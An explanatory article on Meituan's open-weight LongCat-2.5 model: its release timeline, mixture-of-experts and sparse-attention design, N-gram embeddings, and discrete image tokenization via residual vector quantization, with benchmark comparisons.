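# LongCat-2.5: Meituan's open-weight model for vision and coding

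## What did Meituan release, and when?

On 9 November 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan published the weights of LongCat-2.5, a large language model that takes in text, images and video and produces text, including code. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and other people can use them to run the model on their own machines. Meituan put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, under the MIT License, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. It had introduced the model one week earlier, as Franzen reported in the VentureBeat article *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision* (2026).

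Meituan is best known for food delivery. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, in *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, likened it to the American company DoorDash and called it a late entrant to a field that already included DeepSeek and ByteDance. Meituan set up its LongCat team in 2023 and has used earlier LongCat models in its apps for assistants that recommend restaurants and hotels and place orders. On a results call on 28 August 2026, its chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors that Meituan would not become a "token factory" and that its models would support its main business, according to the Beijing News reporter 秦 (2026) in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*. Meituan does sell access to LongCat-2.5, but because it mainly earns its money from deliveries, it presumably has less to lose by giving the model away than a company that depends on selling access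 to its models.

### The terms in the announcement

Meituan's technical team announced LongCat-2.5 as a natively multimodal model for long-horizon agent tasks, with 1.6 trillion parameters in total and about 48 billion active for each token, as the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *美团技术团队发布LongCat-2.5* (2026).

A token is the unit a language model works in. It can be a short word, a piece of a longer one, a punctuation mark or, in LongCat-2.5, a coded piece of an image. The model calculates which token is likely to come next in a sequence, adds one to the end and repeats the process. The parameters are the numbers used in this calculation. Training adjusts them gradually until the predictions are good, and after that they stay fixed.

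A model has open weights when the company publishes the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model or train it further for their own purposes. Most Chinese reports of the release, and some English ones about earlier LongCat models, use the phrase "open source", but open weights are narrower because the company need not publish its training data or code. Without those, other people can't repeat the training or check what went into it.

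LongCat-2.5 has two parameter counts, total and active, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of its network consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, about 3% of the total. The active count largely determines how much computation each token requires, while the total determines how much memory the machine needs, since the next token may go to any of the experts. Even at one byte per parameter, the model's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes.

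Meituan's first LongCat model shows why the company's active parameter counts are approximate. It had 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" ones, according to *LongCat-Flash* (2025), an LMSYS post about running the model with the serving software SGLang. Zero-computation experts return tokens unchanged, using almost no compute. The number of active parameters therefore varied from 18.6 billion to 31.3 billion, averaging 27 billion.

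LongCat-2.5 can take into account up to one million tokens at once, or around 750,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb. This limit, called the context window, applies to instructions, documents, images and the record of earlier steps together.

A window this large is mainly useful to an agent, a model that works in steps, uses tools and reacts to the results. An agent repairing a program might open a file, change a line, run the tests, get an error message and try something else. Each step adds tokens to the record. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier model, describes agentic tasks as typically involving long chains of steps in environments that differ considerably. "Long-horizon" in the announcement refers to the length of those chains.

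A model by itself only produces tokens, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to open a file or run a test. The harness gives the model its tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and determines when the task is over. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is one example. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, which complicates any comparison of agents' scores.

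"Natively multimodal" means that images and text go through the same main network. Meituan chose this design for LongCat-2.5 instead of attaching a separate vision module to a language model, according to 杨 (2026) in *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源*, a report for the technology site DoNews.

### From LongCat-Flash-Chat to LongCat-2.5

The LongCat line began on 1 September 2025, when Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Chat on Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and its own website. According to Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025), the model had 560 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, meaning it did not write out intermediate steps before answering. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, gives its context length as 128,000 tokens. Meituan released separate models for reasoning, including LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 in January 2026, which also had 560 billion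 parameters in total.

In March 2026 Meituan released LongCat-Next, a research model that put images, sound and text into a single stream of tokens. It could generate images as well as interpret them. LongCat AI's *News & Updates*, a release log on a website that may not be Meituan's own, lists the paper, code, weights, a demonstration and a blog post as released together. LongCat-Next was a forerunner of LongCat-2.5, which turns images into tokens in a similar way.

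Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as before, and a context window of a million tokens, both matching DeepSeek's flagship model at the time, according to Shen (2026) in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. Most of the first headlines were about Meituan's use of Chinese-made processors to train it. The weights were not ready at the announcement, so Meituan released them on 6 July, in three numerical formats of differing precision and with code for running the model on Chinese chips, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *美团开源万亿参数大模型LongCat-2.0，同步开放国产卡推理代码* (2026).

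On 25 September, Meituan put LongCat-2.5-Preview on its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Unlike LongCat-2.0, the preview could take in images, and TechNode treated this as the main addition in *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026). In its changelog, which the technology site IT之家 reprinted in *美团上线LongCat-2.5-Preview模型* (2026), Meituan also promised close adaptation to five harnesses that developers already use: Claude Code, Hermes, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Kilo Code. People could also try the preview on the web, but they could not download it.

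Meituan released the finished LongCat-2.5 on 2 November, again as a hosted service first. It was available through Meituan's online chat and API, with releases on GitHub and Hugging Face to follow, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). Its two parameter counts are the same as those of LongCat-2.0, so any difference in ability must come from the new handling of images and from further training.

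Meituan released the weights of LongCat-2.5 on 9 November. The most exact account, a Beijing Business Daily notice that 东方财富网 carried as *LongCat-2.5开源* (2026), puts the release that evening. Franzen also gives the 9th, but 钛媒体, in *美团LongCat-2.5开源*, gives the 10th. Most of the Chinese press covered the release on the 10th, and 钛媒体 posted its item at 13:54 that day, some hours after DoNews. Time zones add to the confusion, since Franzen's article went up on the afternoon of the 9th in California, when it was already the morning of the 10th in Beijing.

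### The basic specification

| | LongCat-2.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | about 48 billion |
| Context window | 1 million tokens |
| Takes in | text, images, video |
| Produces | text, including code |
| Weights | on Hugging Face since 9 November 2026, MIT License |

These are Meituan's figures, and the press has repeated them without variation. Some of them need a gloss.

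The preview's changelog mentioned only images. Franzen describes Meituan's API guide for the finished model, which also covers video. Developers can put an image directly into a request or give its web address, but the only documented way to submit a video is by web address. Franzen calls this "a meaningful constraint" for teams that work with internal screen recordings, since they would first have to put the recordings somewhere the service can fetch them.

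LongCat-2.5 outputs only text, so it does the creative design and 3D work that Meituan advertises by writing code. For example, 智东西, in *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026), asked it to animate a pelican riding a bicycle in HTML, the language of web pages, and a browser drew the animation from that code. LongCat-Next, by contrast, could produce image tokens directly.

LongCat-2.5's advertised million-token window calls for some caution because the files released with its predecessor, LongCat-2.0, set a lower default limit. *LongCat 2.0*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, reports that Meituan advertised a native window of one million tokens for that model, but the configuration file set the maximum at 262,144, with provision for extending it to 983,040. The vendor interpreted the advertised figure as the length used in training and 262,144 as the default for the released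 files. LongCat-2.5's training probably did reach the advertised length, since 秦 reports that Meituan used sequences of up to a million tokens in the middle stage of training, which used trillions of tokens in all. A downloaded copy may still have a lower default limit, so it is worth checking the configuration file before running one.

The maximum length of a single answer is less clear. The short launch notices from TechNode and 每日经济新闻 don't include an output limit for LongCat-2.5. For the earlier LongCat-2.0, OpenRouter's *LongCat 2.0*, a listing on a service that passes requests to many companies' models, allows up to 262,144 tokens of output, while eesel AI found a limit of 128,000 on Meituan's own API. These figures can both be right, because each host can set its own limit, but they are only a rough guide to LongCat-2.5's limit.

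LongCat-2.5 evidently works through a problem in writing before it answers, since 杨 describes measures that Meituan took in training to stop it from repeating its own thoughts. The launch notices don't mention whether users can switch this off to get quicker and cheaper answers. The omission is weak evidence either way, because each notice is only about a paragraph long.

### What Meituan published, and what it kept

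Meituan's main release is the checkpoint, the complete set of weights at the end of training. It is on Hugging Face with a model card, a page that describes the model to potential users and includes Meituan's benchmark scores. A technical blog post from the launch covers the training, the work on Chinese chips and several examples, including an interactive fluid simulation, a 3D exhibition and an analysis of a brand's profits across its sales channels. Meituan has also published a price list and a guide to sending images and video through the API. Nearly everything the press has reported about how LongCat-2.5 works comes from the blog post and the model card, so most of these reports do not independently confirm one another.

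Code is a less certain item. TechNode's launch notice promised a GitHub release, but the notices of 10 November from 钛媒体 and 东方财富网 cover only the licence and the specification. A GitHub page can also hold very little. eesel AI looked at the one for LongCat-2.0 and found a description, a licence and three images, with the weights over on Hugging Face. That is hard to square with the inference code that 凤凰网科技 reported for the same model, unless Meituan had put the code somewhere else. (Inference code runs a finished model. It is of no help in training one.)

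杨 reports that Meituan trained the model on many records of real long-horizon tasks and turned agents' failed attempts into practice tasks. No report of the release mentions Meituan publishing the training data or the practice tasks. 杨 presents the engineering as a reference for outside developers who want to reproduce it or build on it. The blog post does explain many techniques that another team could try, but without the data and the tasks, nobody outside Meituan can retrain LongCat-2.5 from scratch or check whether benchmark questions were in its training data.

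## How does the underlying language model work?

LongCat-2.5's language model very probably has the same design as the text-only LongCat-2.0. In the launch statement summarised in IT之家's *美团龙猫发布LongCat-2.5原生多模态AI模型* (2026), Meituan attributes the gains to visual tokens, more training on long tasks and better infrastructure. The statement mentions no change to the experts, attention or the way text enters the network, and the parameter counts are the same. LongCat-2.5 is certainly still a mixture of experts, since 杨 describes how Meituan compressed the experts' weights. 杨 also writes that Meituan adapted the architecture to Chinese chips with little memory, but names no part that differs from LongCat-2.0. Smaller settings, such as the number of experts per token, could have changed without affecting the rounded parameter counts.

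According to the LongCat-2.0 model card, Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. That is about three times the 11 trillion it used for LongCat-Flash-Lite, a much smaller model from January 2026 on which it tried out several of the same parts. LongCat-2.0's training also included hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences a million tokens long. 秦 reports that LongCat-2.5 builds on LongCat-2.0. The two models are the same size, so Meituan probably continued from the older model's weights, in which case LongCat-2.5 also benefits from that pretraining.

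### One token's path through the experts

The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer revises in turn. According to ApX, a website that lists AI model specifications, LongCat-2.0 has 38 layers and uses vectors of about 8,200 numbers. Broadly, each layer uses attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, and experts to process each token separately.

The router has a vector rᵢ for each expert i. It multiplies this with the token's vector x, number by number, and adds up the products to get a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

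pᵢ = exp(rᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ · x)

By ApX's listing, the router selects 12 experts for each token. Each selected expert Eᵢ is a small network that calculates a new vector from x. The layer multiplies each result by the expert's weight, adds them all up and scales the sum by a constant s:

y = s × Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the 12 selected experts

The constant is there because 12 weights out of several hundred usually add up to much less than 1. The model then adds the result y to the token's vector.

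In most mixture-of-experts models, every token uses the same number of parameters. In Meituan's models, the number varies because of the zero-computation experts introduced with LongCat-Flash, which return their input unchanged. The router scores them like any other expert, so if four of a token's 12 experts are of this kind, only the other eight do any computation. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) presents this as a way to match the amount of computation to what the context demands. In a line of code, for instance, a closing bracket is often easier to predict than the name of the next function.

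LongCat-2.0 uses between about 33 billion and 56 billion of its 1,600 billion parameters for each token (2.1% to 3.5%), with an average of about 48 billion (3%). ApX gives the inner width of each expert as about 2,000, so an expert's three weight matrices hold about 50 million parameters (3 × 8,192 × 2,048). Twelve such experts in each of 38 layers come to 23 billion, which matches the difference between 33 and 56 billion. If so, the lower figure would be what every token uses, including attention, and the upper figure would be for a token that gets no zero-computation experts. The average corresponds to about eight ordinary experts out of 12, since 33 + (8/12 × 23) ≈ 48.

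ApX lists 768 experts without separating the two kinds. They are probably all ordinary experts, because 768 of this size in 38 layers hold 1.47 trillion parameters, about as many as the model's advertised total requires. The zero-computation experts would be additional. The figure is easy to misread because LongCat-Flash also has 768 experts, but 256 of those are zero-computation experts and only 512 are ordinary.

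Without a correction, training would tend to favour the ordinary experts, because more computation usually improves predictions. Meituan therefore adds an adjustable bias to each expert's weight when the router selects experts, but not when the model sums their outputs. A PID controller, a feedback rule also used to hold industrial ovens at a set temperature, adjusts the biases during training to keep the average amount of computation on target.

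LongCat-Flash also introduced shortcut connections between the parts of a layer, which allow chips to calculate while they exchange data for the experts.

### Looking up short runs of tokens

Before the first layer, a language model turns each token into a vector, normally using an embedding table that stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The token "memory" therefore starts with the same vector in "in memory of" as in "out of memory", and the layers have to distinguish the two meanings. N-gram Embedding adds stored vectors for short runs of tokens. For the last token of "out of memory", the model could look up the vectors for "memory", "of memory" and "out of memory" and average them.

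There are far too many possible runs to give each its own row in a table. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, used a hash, a formula that assigns every run to one of a limited number of rows. Each token has a number t, so for a vocabulary of size V₀ and a table with V rows, the formula for a pair is:

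row = (tᵢ + V₀ × tᵢ₋₁) mod V

Here "mod V" means the remainder after division by V. Different pairs sometimes collide, meaning they land on the same row and share its vector. To reduce the effect of collisions, Liu and colleagues split the table into sub-tables of different sizes, so that runs that share a row in one sub-table often have separate rows in another. They also found that collisions increase sharply when V is close to a whole multiple of V₀. This follows from the formula, because if V is exactly 30 times V₀, all the pairs that end in the same token share just 30 rows.

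A lookup takes about the same time however large the table is, so Meituan can add many parameters this way with little extra computation. Adding experts has the same advantage. To find out which was the better use of parameters, Liu and colleagues trained small models on 300 billion tokens each and compared models of equal total size, with the extra parameters either in experts or in N-gram tables.

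When a model had few experts, adding more helped more than adding N-gram tables. But each further improvement of the same size required multiplying the number of experts, and past a certain sparsity the tables gave more accurate predictions for the same total size. They lost this advantage when they took up more than about half of all parameters. The advantage also depended on the model's width and depth. In models with 280 million active parameters, the tables did worse than extra experts once the total exceeded 30 times the active count, while in wider models with 1.3 billion active parameters they were still clearly better at 50 times. Their advantage shrank markedly beyond 20 layers.

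LongCat-2.0 has 135 billion parameters in its N-gram tables, or 8% of the total, well below the ceiling of one half. It has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, and it is much wider than any of the test models. Its 38 layers are less favourable, though Liu and colleagues still saw a benefit at 40 layers.

The largest comparison was between LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in N-gram tables, and a matching model that has extra experts instead. After 1.3 trillion tokens of training, LongCat-Flash-Lite scored higher on nine of eleven benchmarks. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 43.7 and the other model scored 38.5. The coding gains were smaller, with two to three points on two benchmarks and no gain on the third.

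The LongCat-2.0 model card goes much further, claiming that following the rules on sparsity and share will "guarantee the robust superiority" of N-gram Embedding over a model of equal size that uses only experts. That claim is too strong, because LongCat-2.0 is more than 20 times the size of the largest pair of models that Liu and colleagues compared. Their results still make N-gram Embedding a sensible bet.

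The tables are also in the weights that Meituan released for LongCat-2.0. *LongCat 2.0 2bit*, a compressed conversion by the outside developer pipenetwork, lists them along with the zero-computation experts, which it calls "identity experts", and the indexer for the model's sparse attention.

### Why long texts are expensive

In attention, the model calculates three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The thousandth token takes a thousand comparisons, so a text of L tokens takes about L²/2 in total, and doubling the length quadruples the work. At a million tokens, full attention requires about 500 billion comparisons in each attention head of each layer. ApX lists 64 heads per layer.

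LongCat Sparse Attention avoids most of this work by selecting a small subset of earlier tokens. It builds on a method from DeepSeek, which adds a small network called an indexer to the attention layer. The indexer gives each earlier token s a quick score for its relevance to the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The indexer gives each token s a score. Each head j compares a short query qⱼ with the token's short key kₛ and counts a negative match as zero, and the indexer adds the heads' results, weighted by wⱼ. The model then applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores, 2,048 in Meituan's tests. During training, the indexer learns to imitate the attention weights that full attention would produce.

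The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so the total work still grows with the square of the length, though the total is much smaller. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed DeepSeek's method on Meituan's chips during text generation in *LongCat Sparse Attention*. The indexer took 26% of an attention layer's time at 4,000 tokens and 90% at a million. The selected tokens were also scattered across memory, and fetching them one by one used only about 4.5% of the available memory bandwidth. Meituan made three changes to deal with these problems.

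Streaming-aware Indexing reduces the scattered reading. It reserves about half of the 2,048 places for the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024, which the chip can read in unbroken blocks. Fixing these places in advance loses little, because the opening and most recent tokens received about 83% of the attention weight in a version of LongCat-Flash-Lite with full attention. When Zan and colleagues fixed 75% of the places, the model became worse at finding a particular line in a text of 128,000 tokens. With half of them fixed, it scored 56.6 on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, compared with 55.9 for full attention. Streaming-aware Indexing made an attention layer 1.49 times as fast at reading a 4,000-token prompt, but only 1.02 times as fast at a million tokens, where the indexer takes up nearly all the time.

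Cross-layer Indexing halves the indexer's work by using each selection in two neighbouring layers. The indexer has to be trained to serve both. With that training, the model found the right line in a 128,000-token text 96% of the time, compared with 70% when Zan and colleagues reused one layer's selection in the next without it. Sharing a selection among four layers reduced accuracy to 82%, so they stopped at two. LongCat-2.0 also shares each selection between two layers, according to its model card. It has an add-on that drafts three tokens ahead for the main model to check, using a single selection for all three.

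Hierarchical Indexing reduces the number of tokens the indexer has to score. It divides the text into pages of 128 tokens, scores each page using averages over groups of eight tokens, and keeps the 1,024 highest-scoring pages. The indexer then scores only the tokens on those pages. This made the indexer 4.1 times as fast at a million tokens but slower at 128,000, where there are too few pages to discard. Meituan therefore uses Hierarchical Indexing only for prompts of 256,000 tokens or more.

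Suppose LongCat-2.5 uses the settings from these tests and is processing the last token of a million-token prompt. Full attention would compare that token with a million tokens in every head. With all three changes, the indexer first scores about 125,000 averages, one for every eight tokens, and keeps 1,024 pages containing 131,072 tokens. It then scores those tokens individually and selects 1,008. Adding the 16 opening tokens and the 1,024 most recent gives 2,048 full comparisons, nearly 500 times fewer than with full attention. The indexer computes about 256,000 quick scores in total, and the next layer reuses its selection.

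### What sparse attention costs in quality

Zan and colleagues found little difference in quality between sparse and full attention. On HELMET, the final LongCat-Flash-Lite models scored 59.0 with LongCat Sparse Attention and 58.5 with full attention. The 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash scored 64.4 with sparse attention and 62.7 with full attention, but mostly because the full-attention version wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often. Neither kind of attention was consistently better on general knowledge, reasoning and coding.

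Hierarchical Indexing is the part with a visible cost. Meituan adds it only when running a finished model, so Zan and colleagues could test the same model with and without it. They used LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, a version of the small model with a million-token window, and its score fell on all five coding benchmarks:

| Coding benchmark | Without Hierarchical Indexing | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
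| SWE-Bench Verified | 68.2 | 65.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| LongCodeQA | 62.3 | 59.4 |

Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for five out of five, and Meituan built LongCat-2.5 to repair code. A much larger model may be less affected. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights could also skip this step, but long prompts would then take longer to process.

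Meituan's largest saving was in training. At a million tokens, one attention layer trained 7.7 times as fast with LongCat Sparse Attention as with full attention, although it was slower at 32,000. Zan and colleagues say this saving made it practical to train LongCat-2.0 on million-token sequences with limited computing power. The method does not reduce the memory a long text takes up, because the model might select any earlier token later and so has to keep an entry for every one.

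## How does the model take in images and video?

The layers described so far work on vectors, one for each token. The model looks up vectors for text in tables, but an image is a grid of pixels with no predefined vocabulary. Most multimodal models compute vectors directly from the pixels. LongCat-2.5 instead converts the image into discrete tokens, which are entries in fixed lists, and then looks up vectors for those entries much as it does for words.

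Meituan took this method from LongCat-Next, its March 2026 research model, according to 智东西's account of the launch blog. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *LongCat-Next*. They built their model on the much smaller LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has about 3 billion active parameters. 智东西 names the same steps for LongCat-2.5 but gives no sizes, so the exact settings below are LongCat-Next's. LongCat-2.5 may well use different ones, because Xiao and colleagues planned to update the visual tokenizer, which turns images into tokens.

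### Continuous vectors or discrete tokens

In the continuous design, a vision encoder (a network trained on images) divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A connecting layer then converts these vectors to the width the language model uses. The vectors are continuous, meaning each number in them can take any value. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL works this way.

This design passes on everything the encoder computed, without rounding. It also needs less training, because the encoder's vectors already contain a lot of information about the picture and the language model only has to learn to use it.

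Xiao and colleagues object that the continuous design treats vision as an add-on to a language model. With discrete tokens, a model can learn from images as it does from text, by predicting the next token, and it can produce images the same way. Reinforcement learning methods for text also work for images, because the model picks each image token from a finite list. The ability to produce images is probably the best argument for discrete tokens, but LongCat-2.5 has no use for it because it outputs only text. It still gains simpler training and very compact image data.

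The tokenizer loses detail when it replaces a vector with an entry from a list, because different vectors that get the same entry become identical. This hardly matters for recognising a dog in a photograph, but it could matter for noticing that a button in a screenshot sits two pixels too low.

Xiao and colleagues set themselves a standard they call semantic completeness. For an image I, its tokens z, a question Q and an answer A, they want:

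P(A | z, Q) ≈ P(A | I, Q)

The tokens should lead to the same answers as the original image. They can drop some texture as long as no question depends on it, so whether a tokenizer is good enough depends on what people ask about the images.

### From pixels to features

The tokenizer also starts with an encoder, which Meituan calls a semantic-and-aligned encoder (SAE). In most AI research, SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, an unrelated tool for interpreting models. "Aligned" here means aligned with language. Developers train such an encoder first to match pictures with captions, then to support detailed answers about the pictures, including answers that require reading small text. Its vectors, or features, therefore tend to reflect what people say and ask about images.

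Xiao and colleagues used the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL rather than training their own. It computes one feature for each square of 28 × 28 pixels and works at the image's own resolution, so there is no need to crop the image or resize it to a standard shape. A screenshot of 1,400 × 840 pixels becomes a grid of 50 × 30 features, or 1,500. The largest images in the tokenizer's training measured 1,736 × 1,736 pixels, which makes 3,844 features.

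### Residual vector quantization

Quantization means replacing a value with the nearest one on a list. For vectors, the list is called a codebook. A single codebook would need an enormous number of entries to describe every feature closely. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) uses several codebooks in turn, and each one corrects the error that the earlier ones left. With z as the encoder's feature, f as a learned conversion and L as the number of levels, the steps are:

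r₀ = f(z)

qₗ = the entry in codebook l that is nearest to rₗ₋₁

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ − qₗ

ẑ = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_L

Here rₗ is the residual, the error that remains after level l, and ẑ is the final approximation.

Suppose the features have only two numbers each, and there are two levels with four entries:

| Code | Codebook 1 | Codebook 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (−0.4, 0.1) |
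| 3 | (1, 3) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (0, −0.5) |

For example, the feature r₀ = (2.3, 0.8) is closest to code 2 in codebook 1, at (2, 1). Subtracting that entry leaves a residual of (0.3, −0.2). The closest entry to the residual in codebook 2 is code 3, at (0.4, −0.2), which leaves (−0.1, 0). The tokenizer stores the feature as the pair of codes 2 and 3. Adding the two entries gives (2.4, 0.8), which is 0.1 away from the original. With codebook 1 alone, the error would have been about 0.36.

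The two codebooks hold eight vectors in total but can describe 16 points, because any entry in one can be combined with any entry in the other. This advantage grows quickly with more levels. LongCat-Next has eight levels of 16,384 entries, so it stores 131,072 vectors and can describe 16,384⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10³³. Xiao and colleagues found that two levels preserved the features only slightly better than a single codebook, while eight preserved them much better.

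The tokenizer was trained on about 50 million images. During training, each codebook entry moves towards the running average of the vectors assigned to it. If hardly any vectors are assigned to an entry, the training program replaces it with a vector from the current batch so that it doesn't go unused.

### How the language model reads the codes

The language model receives only the codes, not the approximation ẑ. It has its own embedding table, with a vector for each code at each level. In the example above, it would look up the embeddings for code 2 at level 1 and code 3 at level 2, and add them. LongCat-Next adds the embeddings of a square's eight codes in this way, so each square of the image takes up one position in the sequence. If LongCat-2.5 has codebooks of the same size and keeps LongCat-2.0's vector width, its table holds about 1.1 billion parameters, less than 0.1% of the total.

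These embeddings start out random. Xiao and colleagues first trained them with the backbone (the main language model) frozen, so that it would not adapt to meaningless input, and then trained both together. LongCat-2.5 also learns its image embeddings jointly with the backbone, according to 智东西. The model therefore learns what each code means during the backbone's training, and the codebooks only determine which squares share a code.

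From there on, image tokens pass through the same attention layers, router and experts as text. Some experts in LongCat-Next came to specialise in images or sound, although the design did not assign them to either. The average expert also processed about 15% more tokens than in the text-only version, perhaps because the router sent fewer tokens to the zero-computation experts.

### Computing image tokens once

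Meituan keeps the encoder and codebooks fixed while it trains the language model, so a given image always produces the same codes. It can run the tokenizer on every training image in advance, save the codes and leave the encoder out of the main training run. 智东西 reports that Meituan does this for LongCat-2.5, and that saving the codes in advance makes long sequences easier to pack and split and helps balance the load between chips.

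LongCat-Next's codes are also small. Each square of 28 × 28 pixels has eight codes of 14 bits, which take 14 bytes in total, compared with 2,352 bytes for the square's uncompressed colours. The 1,400 × 840 screenshot takes 21 kilobytes. A continuous model that stored a vector of 4,000 two-byte numbers for each square would need 12 megabytes for the same screenshot.

A developer could cache continuous vectors too, if the encoder stays fixed. But many developers train the encoder along with the language model, and each update to the encoder makes the stored vectors outdated. Meituan gives up the chance to improve its encoder this way, so if its tokenizer drops a detail, further training of the language model can't recover it.

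杨 writes that caching also lowers the cost of running the finished model. That should help most when the same image is reused, such as a design mock-up that an agent consults in many sessions. Each new screenshot still has to go through the encoder once, and an agent that keeps checking its work in a browser produces many of them.

### How much does discrete coding lose?

Xiao and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with continuous vectors and one with discrete tokens, on equal amounts of data. They used five benchmarks. OCRBench, DocVQA and ChartQA test the reading of text, documents and charts, while MMMU and MathVista test reasoning about problems with pictures. Each cell gives the continuous score first and the discrete score second:

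| Benchmark | 4.1 billion training tokens | 9 billion | 305 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | 779 / 598 | 776 / 720 | 858 / 844 |
| DocVQA | 88.2 / 78.0 | 88.9 / 86.7 | 96.0 / 96.0 |
| ChartQA | 80.1 / 71.6 | 80.6 / 76.8 | 84.0 / 84.0 |
| MMMU | 49.8 / 44.8 | 49.1 / 48.0 | 58.0 / 60.0 |
| MathVista | 59.6 / 47.3 | 56.1 / 54.2 | 75.0 / 74.0 |

The discrete models were clearly worse on everything after little training, but the gap had almost disappeared after 305 billion tokens. This fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation that discrete embeddings start from scratch and need more data to catch up.

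They also tested a small extra layer that processes the summed embeddings before they enter the backbone. They say it made learning much faster, but the benchmark results are mixed. At 9 billion tokens, the three reading scores were each about 1.5 points higher (out of 100) with the layer, while MMMU and MathVista scores were 1.8 and 2.5 points lower.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that discrete vision has no inherent performance ceiling. That is a bigger claim than five benchmarks can support.

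The longest-trained pair provides only one comparison, most of its scores are whole numbers, so small differences could be missed, and the discrete model still trailed on OCRBench, where fine detail probably matters most. Even so, the results make it likely that a well-trained discrete model loses little on ordinary questions about documents and charts, though none of the five benchmarks tests whether a model notices a slightly misplaced button.

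The finished LongCat-Next also did about as well as Qwen3-VL-A3B, a continuous model with a similar number of active parameters, scoring higher on 11 of 21 vision benchmarks. It was well ahead on reasoning about scientific charts (60.1 against 48.9 on CharXiv) and well behind on counting objects (82.1 against 90.6 on CountBench). Each model narrowly won one of two tests of finding the right element on a screen. Xiao and colleagues note that LongCat-Next's data included few high-resolution screens. The two models had different training data, so these scores are weaker evidence about the tokenizer than the paired tests are.

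Their attempts to redraw images from the codes show more directly what is lost. The redrawn images kept the layout, objects and written text but were too smooth, so a second network had to fill in texture. Some of this loss happens in the encoder, before any quantization. Qwen's encoder merges neighbouring patches 14 pixels wide into patches 28 pixels wide, and reconstructions were noticeably worse with this step than without it. A continuous model with the same encoder would lose that detail too.

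### Do image and text tokens mix?

Meituan offers a t-SNE plot as evidence that images and text share one space of meaning. A t-SNE plot draws vectors with thousands of numbers as points on a flat page, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. In the plot from the launch blog, image and text embeddings intermingle, and Meituan takes this as a sign that the two have begun to merge, 智东西 reports.

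The plot comes from a smaller mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, not from LongCat-2.5. Xiao and colleagues published a similar plot, with 50,000 points, of LongCat-Next, which is the same size as the smaller model. They also plotted two Alibaba models for comparison. Image and text tokens formed largely separate clusters in Qwen2.5-VL and partly overlapped in Qwen3.5, which Alibaba trained on both images and text from an early stage.

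Mixing of image and text tokens in such a plot suggests that many image tokens have text tokens among their nearest neighbours. It doesn't show that the neighbours match in meaning, since a patch of cat fur could lie next to "cat" or next to "invoice". The plot also changes with the method's settings, and the distances between clusters mean little. Listing the words nearest to each image token and counting how many fit would be a better test. Mixing also doesn't necessarily make a model better at using images. In the paired tests, the continuous model did about as well as the discrete one.

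### Video and the API

The launch reports explain how LongCat-2.5 turns images into tokens but not how it handles video. For LongCat-Next's training data, Xiao and colleagues cut videos into scenes, took key frames and interleaved them with transcribed speech and on-screen text. LongCat-2.5 probably also treats a video as a series of still images. If so, it can miss anything that happens between two frames, such as a menu that flickers for a tenth of a second.

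Frames also use up the context window quickly. At 1,500 tokens per frame, a million tokens would hold 666 frames, or about 11 minutes of video at one frame per second, with no room left for code. Meituan may well shrink the frames or use fewer of them.

LongCat-2.5 also probably can't process sound. Meituan lists only text, images and video as inputs, although LongCat-Next has a tokenizer for audio. A transcript would help with any screen recording that includes a spoken explanation.

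Meituan's API documentation mentions only web addresses as a way to submit video, Franzen reports, so a recording behind a company login won't work. Xiaomi's API for its MiMo models accepts either a web address or the video itself, encoded as plain text in Base64, according to its guide *Video Understanding*.

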